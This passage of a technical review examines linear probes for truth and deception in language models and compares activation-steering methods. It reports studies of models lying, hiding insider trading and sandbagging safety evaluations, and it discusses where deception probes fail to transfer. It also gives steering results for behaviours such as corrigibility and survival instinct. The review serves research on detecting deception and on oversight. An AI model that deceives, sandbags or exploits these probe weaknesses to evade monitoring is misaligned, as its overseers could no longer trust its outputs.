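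Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the XOR from the mean difference. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, adding negated city statements improved average accuracy on other datasets, mainly because the probes did better on other negated statements. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier around t_G and tested it on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model lied. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, its accuracy was 95 per cent, against 79 per cent for logistic regression.

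A commenter on that summary asked whether t_G might be a mixture that includes, for example, the XOR of truth and being in French. If every training statement is in English, this XOR matches truth exactly, and balancing negation doesn't separate the two. The reply was that nobody can test every possible change of distribution, but that t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, different final punctuation and the realistic lies.

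### Truth and deception across datasets

Some probes transfer well. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple data, such as responses to roleplaying scenarios, and tested them on responses in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones, though Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered this insufficient as a robust defence. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on each of four datasets and tested it on the others. Given both the question and the answer, the detector had AUROCs mostly between 0.75 and 0.93.

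Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found much worse transfer in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between different kinds of task. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity transferred better.

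Calling these probes "orthogonal" overstates how much they differ. In 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 between two random directions would be about 24 standard deviations from zero, so probes that similar have a good deal in common. But the shift from wrong to right answers clearly varies with the task. The data also separated more distinctly into clusters by task than into right and wrong answers, so either class, pooled over all seven datasets, would probably have several peaks.

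Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both patterns in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and ethics. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each dataset and worked well across all five. Their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match the user's. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the user's expectation and counted as a lie.

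The second case changes what the label means. A probe that tracked only factual truth would get nearly all of these inputs backwards, so an AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the prompt also altered the activations. Chat training seems to reduce probe performance on sycophantic lies. Probes for four kinds of factual truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies before chat training, compared with 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in an 8B model afterwards.

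A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single dataset fails to find it. But joint training can succeed without a shared direction. Suppose the classes in each of seven datasets are separated by a shift of 10σ, perpendicular to the shifts in the other six. The sum of the seven directions still separates the classes in each dataset by 10σ/√7, or 3.8σ, which gives 97 per cent accuracy. This probe would do no better than chance on an eighth dataset whose shift was perpendicular to all seven. Testing on a dataset left out of training therefore gives better evidence of a shared direction. When Azizian and colleagues did this, accuracy dropped substantially on the missing dataset, although a probe trained on all seven had come close to the task-specific probes. Ying and colleagues also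 suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

They also found a better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine. For probes wA and wB and covariance Σ, the Mahalanobis cosine is

wAᵀΣwB / √((wAᵀΣwA)(wBᵀΣwB))

If the classes in the new dataset are Gaussian with shared covariance Σ, this is exactly the fraction of the best achievable d′ that the old probe retains, because the best new probe is wB = Σ⁻¹Δμ′ and so wAᵀΔμ′ = wAᵀΣwB. Ying and colleagues use the covariance of all the test activations instead of the within-class covariance, so their version is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. But calculating it requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can be used to explain a failure but not to predict one.

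In other tests, the probes seem to have relied on features specific to their training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in roleplaying scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 on a dataset where the model confirms or denies insider trading, 0.706 on one where it writes a report about its trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new datasets had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations still contained information about deception.

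Yoo and Skapars then limited the roleplaying probe to between 8 and 15 principal components, chosen using labels from the new dataset. This raised AUROC by more than 0.2 on both of the harder datasets. Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse, so high variance doesn't reliably identify the features that transfer. They also tried keeping the components that a sandbagging probe used most, but fitting the weights on roleplaying. AUROC on sandbagging fell below 0.5, which suggests that some of these components are related to deception in opposite ways in the two datasets.

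The same problem can persist when researchers have more information about the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models and tested them on types of lie absent from training. Access to more layers did not always help, possibly because extra layers also provide more features that happen to match the labels in training.

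If probes fail on new data because some features were constant or correlated in training, more varied training data should help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the diversity of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples. A single probe trained on varied data may still perform worse than specialized probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues improved AUROC by 0.032 with one probe for all types of deception and by 0.108 with a probe matched to each type, though they chose the matches after seeing the results.

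Training the network can also make a probe fail. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. When models were prompted to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. But every activation-based detector did much worse on the models trained to lie. Training changes the weights, so the same text can produce different activations, and a probe's direction may no longer represent the same concept.

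### What a score on the same dataset supports

A probe that does well on held-out inputs from its training dataset will probably also do well on new inputs collected in the same way. Its performance also shows that some linear function of the activations matches the labels in that dataset. That function could reflect the concept, a correlated feature, the XOR of the concept with a feature that never varied in the dataset, or a mixture of these.

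Researchers can learn more from the same held-out inputs by scoring groups separately. In the correlated example, the mean difference is 94.8 per cent accurate overall but only 75.4 per cent accurate where a and b disagree. If new data contain the same four clusters in different proportions, overall accuracy cannot fall below accuracy on the worst cluster. Scoring groups separately requires labels for b and enough inputs where a and b disagree. If b never varies, two of the four clusters are missing, and even a perfect held-out score doesn't show how the probe performs when b changes.

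When a linear probe fails on new data, the network may still represent the concept linearly there. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear probes for the correctness of a model's answers performed well when trained and tested on the same dataset, even where transfer between datasets failed. So it helps to train a second probe on the new data and compare the two.

| Old probe on the new data | Probe trained on the new data | Likely explanation |
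|---|---|---|
| AUROC holds, accuracy falls | Accurate | Both classes moved relative to the threshold |
| AUROC near 0.5 | Accurate | The old weights are nearly perpendicular to the new mean difference, or the scores now vary much more |
| AUROC well below 0.5 | Accurate | The old probe relies on something whose relation to the concept has reversed |
| AUROC near 0.5 | Inaccurate | The concept isn't linearly readable there, or there are too few examples |

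If the second probe works, the researcher can test whether a suspected feature b is responsible by calculating the mean difference for a separately where b is true and where b is false. In the correlated example, both differences are μa, so the network's representation of a hasn't changed and balancing b in the training data would fix the probe. In the constant-feature example, the differences are 2(u − x) and 2(u + x). Balancing b then gives a probe along u, but the shift for a still depends on b.

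## How violations affect steering

A probe only has to tell the two classes apart, whereas a steering vector has to move activations to the right place. Suppose we add the mean difference Δμ to the activations of inputs without the concept. The results have the same distribution as activations with the concept only if

p₁(h) = p₀(h − Δμ)

at every h, where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the classes with and without the concept. In other words, one class has to be a translated copy of the other. If Δμ fails, every other fixed vector fails too, because adding v moves the class mean by v, and the means match only when v equals Δμ.

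### Translated copies

Translated copies share a covariance, since adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change how the activations vary. Gaussian classes that share a covariance are also translated copies of each other, because a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian.

For other distribution shapes, shared covariance is not enough. Suppose the activation is a single number, distributed as N(0, 1) without the concept. With the concept, it forms two equally common Gaussian clusters centred on 3.04 and 4.96, each with standard deviation 0.28. This class has mean 4 and variance 0.96² + 0.28² = 1, so the variances match. But adding 4 to the activations without the concept puts 38 per cent of them within half a unit of 4, in the gap between the clusters, where only 5 per cent of activations with the concept lie. Changing the steering strength doesn't help, because it only shifts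 the single peak, which cannot match two separate clusters.

Steering with the mean difference still works on distributions with several peaks if the two classes' distributions differ only by a shift. In Marks's four-cluster model with b independent of a, the mean difference is μa, which moves each cluster without a onto the matching cluster with a. When b is correlated with a, the mean difference also includes part of μb. In the earlier example, where b was true for 80 per cent of the inputs with a and 20 per cent of the others, Δμ was μa + 0.6μb. With clusters 4σ apart, this vector moves the centre of the cluster where both features are false to a point 2.4σ from the cluster with only a and 1.6σ from the cluster with both. Adding μa alone would move each cluster onto a target cluster and change only a, but it would not reproduce the target distribution, because b would still be true for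 only 20 per cent of the shifted inputs.

Steering can also change more than the concept, even when it maps one class exactly onto the other. In the toy network with two languages, suppose French texts are one unit more formal than English ones, with the same spread. The French class is then a copy of the English class shifted by (3, 1), so adding that vector turns every English text into a French text that is one unit more formal.

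The translation condition also differs from the condition for linear log-odds. The two Laplace distributions with means 0 and 4 are translated copies of each other, although their log-odds level off at both ends. The exponential distributions with means 1 and 2 have linear log-odds but are not translated copies. Adding 1 to the first makes the means equal but leaves no activations below 1, where 39 per cent of the second lies.

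### When the covariances differ

If both classes are Gaussian but have different covariances, an affine map can still turn one into the other. In one dimension, the map is

h ↦ μ₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(h − μ₀)

which moves the mean and stretches the spread. In d dimensions, a matrix A replaces the ratio σ₁/σ₀, and it must satisfy AΣ₀Aᵀ = Σ₁. Many matrices do, because one can rotate or reflect a class in ways that leave its covariance unchanged. The one that moves activations the least, in average squared distance, is

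A = Σ₀^(−½) (Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½ Σ₀^(−½)

When the covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map reduces to adding Δμ. When they are diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1), A is diag(2, ½), which doubles deviations along the first coordinate and halves them along the second. The minimal map is a sensible default because rotating or reflecting a class could disrupt other features that its variation encodes. But in 4,096 dimensions, A has more than eight million distinct entries to estimate.

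Using a fixed shift instead can work well for steering towards a concept but badly for steering away from it, because the shift does more damage when it moves activations from the wider class to the narrower one. In the earlier pair, N(0, 1) and N(6, 9), adding 6 to the narrow class gives N(6, 1), which is too concentrated, but nearly all the steered activations lie where real ones are common. Subtracting 6 from the wide class gives N(0, 9), and half of those activations fall more than two units from 0, compared with 5 per cent of the real ones.

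### Why the best probe need not steer best

The discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ is used to read out the difference between the classes. Multiplying it by the covariance of all the activations gives a multiple of Δμ, the difference between the class means.

Steering along the probe direction can go wrong when coordinates are correlated, as in the example of two coordinates with correlation 0.9. There, Δμ is (1, 0), but the discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9) because it uses the second coordinate to subtract noise. Adding a vector along the probe with the same length as Δμ moves the first coordinate by 0.74 instead of 1, and the second by −0.67 instead of 0. If the model's behaviour depends on the first coordinate, steering loses about a quarter of its effect. Anything that depends on the second coordinate also changes, even though the concept doesn't shift that coordinate's mean.

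The directions Δμ and Σ⁻¹Δμ coincide when Δμ lies along a principal axis of Σ, because Σ⁻¹ then only rescales it. Otherwise, by Kantorovich's inequality, the cosine of the angle between them is at least 2√c/(1 + c), where c is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. This bound is 0.8 for c = 4 but only about 0.2 for c = 100, and c can be far larger in real activations.

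Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) give a related result in *Genesis Steering* about the shortest route across the boundary between the classes. They assume that the density of all the activations together is constant on ellipsoids, and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the ellipsoids' axes separates the classes perfectly. The mean difference is then perpendicular to the boundary, so it reaches the boundary with the smallest displacement. Because the boundary cuts a single cloud of activations in two, the classes are generally not translated copies of each other. The mean difference can therefore be the best direction by this standard even when it doesn't turn one class into the other.

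### Reading and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested this distinction in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared their regularized directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which approach the direction of the mean difference Δμ as λ grows. They used 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, and added Δμ itself as the end point.

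Each direction was used both to classify held-out texts and to steer the model. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones when the prompt was a review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so comparing directions at arbitrary strengths would be unfair. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set each direction's strength so that all directions produced the same average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

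Probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best at λ between 10τ and 316τ. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were nearer the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where steering along the mean difference had almost no effect. In 55 of the 59, the range of best steering directions didn't overlap the range of best probes.

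The next table gives steering effects relative to that of the mean difference. The first number in each cell is from the main experiment, which used different texts for probing and steering. The second is from a repeat with matched texts.

| Concept | Model | Direction at λ = τ | Best direction, chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
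| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first appeared to steer 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. In the main experiment the researchers had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered after only 24 words and the closing phrase. A mean difference from one kind of text need not be the mean difference for another, so much of the apparent gain probably came from this mismatch. (The 1.87 for Gemma has a different cause. The mean difference itself steered only a third as well once they removed an instruction from the prompt.)

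A simple model explains most of these results. It assumes that behaviour responds only to the component of the push along Δμ. A direction's effect relative to Δμ's is then its cosine with Δμ multiplied by how much harder it can push for the same side effect. Near the best probe, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in all six cases. But the model underestimated the effects of intermediate directions for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so components perpendicular to Δμ also steered there. In Gemma, Δμ had a large component that helped neither probing nor steering.

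A poor covariance estimate can't be the only reason the probe steers badly, because the directions that steered truthfulness so weakly in LLaMA and Qwen classified new answers with AUROCs of about 0.96. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) suggested this explanation in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, where they also found that the mean difference generally steers better than the LDA direction.

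These comparisons support steering with Δμ instead of probe weights. They don't show that the classes are translated copies of each other, since Δμ could work better than probe weights even if no fixed vector shifts the source distribution onto the target distribution.

### Which behaviours are easy to steer

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines why the mean difference steers some behaviours well and others poorly. It uses 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The prompts come in pairs that share a question but end with opposite answers, one of which matches the behaviour. Braun averaged the activation differences within 250 such pairs at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tested the resulting vector on 500 other prompts.

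Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked, d′ along the mean difference and the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. Both had statistically significant rank correlations with the average steering effect size and with the share of prompts on which steering backfired. The two classes were fully separate along the mean difference on the most steerable datasets. On the least steerable ones, they overlapped, and some individual differences were perpendicular to the mean.

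Neither property is part of the translation condition. For example, the classes N(0, 1) and N(0.1, 1) satisfy it exactly, but adding 0.1 to the first to match the second changes hardly anything. Braun found that the two classes had similar shapes along the mean difference for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours. As far as one projection can show, the classes were roughly translated copies even where steering failed.

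Agreement among the differences is closer to the claim that changing the concept always moves the activation by the same vector. If each difference is Δμ plus an unrelated deviation, and the deviations have total variance V, a typical cosine is about

‖Δμ‖/√(‖Δμ‖² + V)

Pair differences can deviate from their mean, Δμ, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the matching answer is "A" in half the pairs and "B" in the rest. The difference between the two letters then adds a vector to half the pair differences and subtracts it from the others, so the vector cancels in the mean but not in individual pairs. If this vector is perpendicular to Δμ and equally long, every pair difference has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with Δμ, even though the behaviour causes the same shift in every pair.

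The more steerable datasets also had longer activation differences. Adding a longer vector is a stronger intervention, which could explain part of the correlations. Repeating the study with the size of the side effect held fixed, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would help separate the strength of the intervention from the quality of its direction.

### Letting the covariances differ

Several methods replace the fixed vector with a push that depends on the activation. WAQS, by Zhu and Khalili, moves each activation along the gradient of the quadratic log-odds:

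h ↦ h + α[Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − h) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − h)]

This map is affine, but it differs from the affine map that turns the first Gaussian into the second. For steering from N(0, 1) to N(6, 9), the bracket equals 2/3 + 8h/9. At h = −1 it is negative, so the step moves the activation away from the target mean. The log-odds still rise, because the wider class is always more likely far from both means. With α = 2.25, the result has the right standard deviation of 3, but its mean is 1.5 instead of 6. Steering can therefore raise the log-odds without making the activation typical of the target class.

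Zhu and Khalili used the TruthfulQA questions to test a simplified version, in which a trained quadratic term adds only one pair of directions to a linear probe. The main score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers.

| Steering method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| Mean difference | 18.8% | 16.4% |
| Linear probe | 13.3% | 16.0% |
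| Average push of the quadratic probe | 13.5% | – |

The last row is a control that applies the quadratic probe's average push to every activation, which removes only the push's dependence on the input. The score drops to that of the linear probe, so the gain doesn't come from a better fixed direction.

A separate experiment on sycophancy measured how much steering changed the gap between the probabilities of two answers. The quadratic probe reduced the gap by 0.078, compared with 0.040 for the mean difference. A version that estimated the two class covariances directly, as the Gaussian theory prescribes, reduced it by 0.056. For corrigibility (accepting correction from people), the results of all the methods were within 0.004 of each other when suppressing the behaviour.

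### Following a curve

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that activations lie on a curved surface, so moving one in a straight line takes it off the surface. The method uses kernel PCA, which finds principal components of the coordinates and their products. It adds the difference between the class means in the space of these components, then approximately maps the result back to an activation.

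To measure the curvature of activation space, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations from each of four datasets, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the codes. Many of the ratios were well above 1, so they concluded that the space isn't flat.

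The conclusion doesn't follow, because the ratio's numerator is in units of activation and its denominator in units of the code. If the decoder multiplied every code by 10, the surface would be flat and every ratio would be 10. A linear decoder that stretched some directions more than others would give a range of ratios, which could differ between concepts. The method also averages over several autoencoders, which lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree.

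Curvature does not necessarily violate the translation condition. For example, if two identical arcs lie side by side, adding one fixed vector to every point on the first gives the second.

On multiple-choice questions, Curveball steered better than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. It raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama-3.2-1B by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the mean difference, and of corrigible answers in Phi-3.5-mini by 93 points, compared with 2. But when another model rated open-ended answers for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, the mean difference did better on three of the four traits in the Llama model. The mean difference raised the rudeness rating by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for Curveball.

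To explain why their adaptive method works, Raval and colleagues divided Llama's corrigibility activations into clusters and showed that each cluster had a different mean difference. But corrigibility was the one behaviour on which the fixed vector had done better than their method on Llama (21 points against 17). This variation therefore doesn't guarantee that an adaptive method will do better than a fixed one.

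### Following nearby examples

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, illustrate their method with the case of two target clusters, where a fixed shift sends activations into the gap. They give each position h the score

average of k(h, b) over target examples b − average of k(h, a) over source examples a

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) is larger for closer points, and then move h in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Each target example attracts the activation and each source example repels it, with nearby examples counting more. Unlike the mean difference, this score can detect two classes that have equal means but different shapes.

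How much more the nearby examples count depends on σ, which Abdullaev and colleagues set to the median distance between examples. An example at that distance gets a weight of 0.61, and one 10 per cent closer gets 0.67. In high dimensions the distances between points are often nearly equal, so the weights are too, and the push is almost parallel to Δμ. The method can therefore send activations to the nearest cluster, as in the illustration, only if the clusters are far apart compared with the rest of the variation.

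The comparison used Gemma-2-9B with a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour on 50 test questions. The clustering method comes from *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, which also assumes that classes contain several clusters.

| Behaviour | No steering | Mean difference | Curveball | Clustering | Kernelized |
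|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 58.5 |
| Survival instinct | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.7 |

The kernelized method clearly beat the mean difference on three behaviours. If it did so because the classes have several clusters, the clustering method should have gained on the same three. It gained on only two of them, and on hallucination it did much worse than the mean difference. A cheaper approximation based on only 64 example points raised corrigibility further, to 51.8 per cent, so a detailed picture of the target distribution doesn't seem to be what matters there. (Curveball had far fewer examples here than in its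 own paper, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

### Detecting differences in variance

Pham and colleagues' method multiplies the activation by a large random matrix and applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope such as 0.7. It then adds the mean difference in this larger space and reverses the first two steps.

A leaky ReLU can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means, because its output is a weighted sum of the input and the input's absolute value. N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) have the same mean, but their mean absolute values are 0.80 and 2.39.

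A method can detect the difference between the classes and still steer in the wrong direction. In this example, the mean difference in the larger space is positive in every coordinate. To undo the leaky ReLU, the method divides negative values by 0.7, which enlarges the change on the negative side. Steering at strength 1 therefore moves each activation towards zero by up to 0.05, even though the target class is the wider one.

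Pham and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much extra signal the larger space contains. The bound grows with the difference in total variance between the classes but subtracts a term proportional to ‖Δμ‖², so it guarantees extra signal only when the variance difference is large enough compared with the mean difference. Opposite differences also cancel in the total, so classes with covariances diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1) would count as having no difference in total variance.

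On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-9B, the method suppressed all six behaviours in the last table better than the mean difference did. For example, it lowered corrigibility from 44 to 9 per cent, while the mean difference lowered it to 19. It was also better at increasing five of the six behaviours, but usually by only a few points. On TruthfulQA, the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers rose to 42.2 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 39.1 per cent in Llama-3-8B, compared with 40.6 and 37.1 per cent for a mean-difference baseline. The TruthfulQA figures come from about 40 questions, so one answer changes the share of true answers by about 2.5 points.

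### Failed condition or more flexible method

A flexible method can outperform a fixed vector even when the condition it relaxes holds. The quadratic, curved and kernelized methods all include the fixed vector, or a close approximation of it, as a special case, so with well-chosen settings they should rarely do worse. In the comparisons above, the researchers also chose each method's strength by how much it changed the target behaviour, without matching side effects across methods. WAQS raised the loss on ordinary text in Llama-2-7B to 2.41, compared with 2.17 for the mean difference, so some of its advantage there may come from intervening more strongly.

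The average-push control in WAQS is the best evidence that the push should depend on the activation, but it doesn't show that unequal covariances are the reason. Some questions may need a larger push even when the classes are Gaussian with identical covariances, and in that case any method that pushes some activations harder than others could help.

A sharper test would measure the violation first and check whether the gain grows with it. WAQS should help most for concepts whose class covariances differ most along the directions that matter, and the kernelized method should help most for those where a dip test finds several peaks. A researcher could also replace the quadratic term with a random one of the same size. If that worked equally well, the class covariances would not explain the gain. None of these papers reports such a test on a language model. Raval and colleagues varied curvature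 in artificial data and found that their method's advantage grew with it, but they measured distance from the target class, not behaviour.

### Changing behaviour without matching the target

Steering can also succeed when the steered activations are distributed very differently from the target class. To change a multiple-choice answer, it only has to make one answer more likely than another. For example, a Gaussian N(0, 1) can be split at 0 into a negative class and a positive class, which are mirror images with means of −0.80 and 0.80. Adding the mean difference, 1.60, moves 89 per cent of the negative class across the boundary. But unsteered activations in the positive class are most common near 0, whereas the steered ones are most common near 1.60 and become rarer towards 0.

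Steering also tolerates violations in real models. Braun computed steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each behaviour. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions, so they can't all be the exact displacement between the same two classes, but they worked about equally well.

Sadeghi and Becker built a steering vector from the difference between questions a model couldn't answer and those it could, and used it to make the model say "I don't know" more often. Qwen's vector, when transferred to Gemma, had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own vector, but it still raised the share of "I don't know" among Gemma's uncertain wrong answers by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own vector and 1 for a random one. In LLaMA and Qwen, even random vectors with the same side effect raised it by 7 and 9 points. Almost any perturbation seems to change answers that the model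 is unsure about.

Steering activations to match the target class at one layer and position doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Later layers may not use the direction, or may get the same information from other positions. In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B, no steering method had much effect on survival instinct or sycophancy.

Testing whether steering reproduces the target distribution requires comparing steered activations with real ones. Adding Δμ gives the two groups the same mean, so by the LEACE theorem a linear probe trained with log loss cannot tell them apart, even if their distributions have different shapes. A nonlinear classifier tested on new inputs could detect a difference in covariance or in the number of clusters, as could the variance comparisons and dip tests described earlier.
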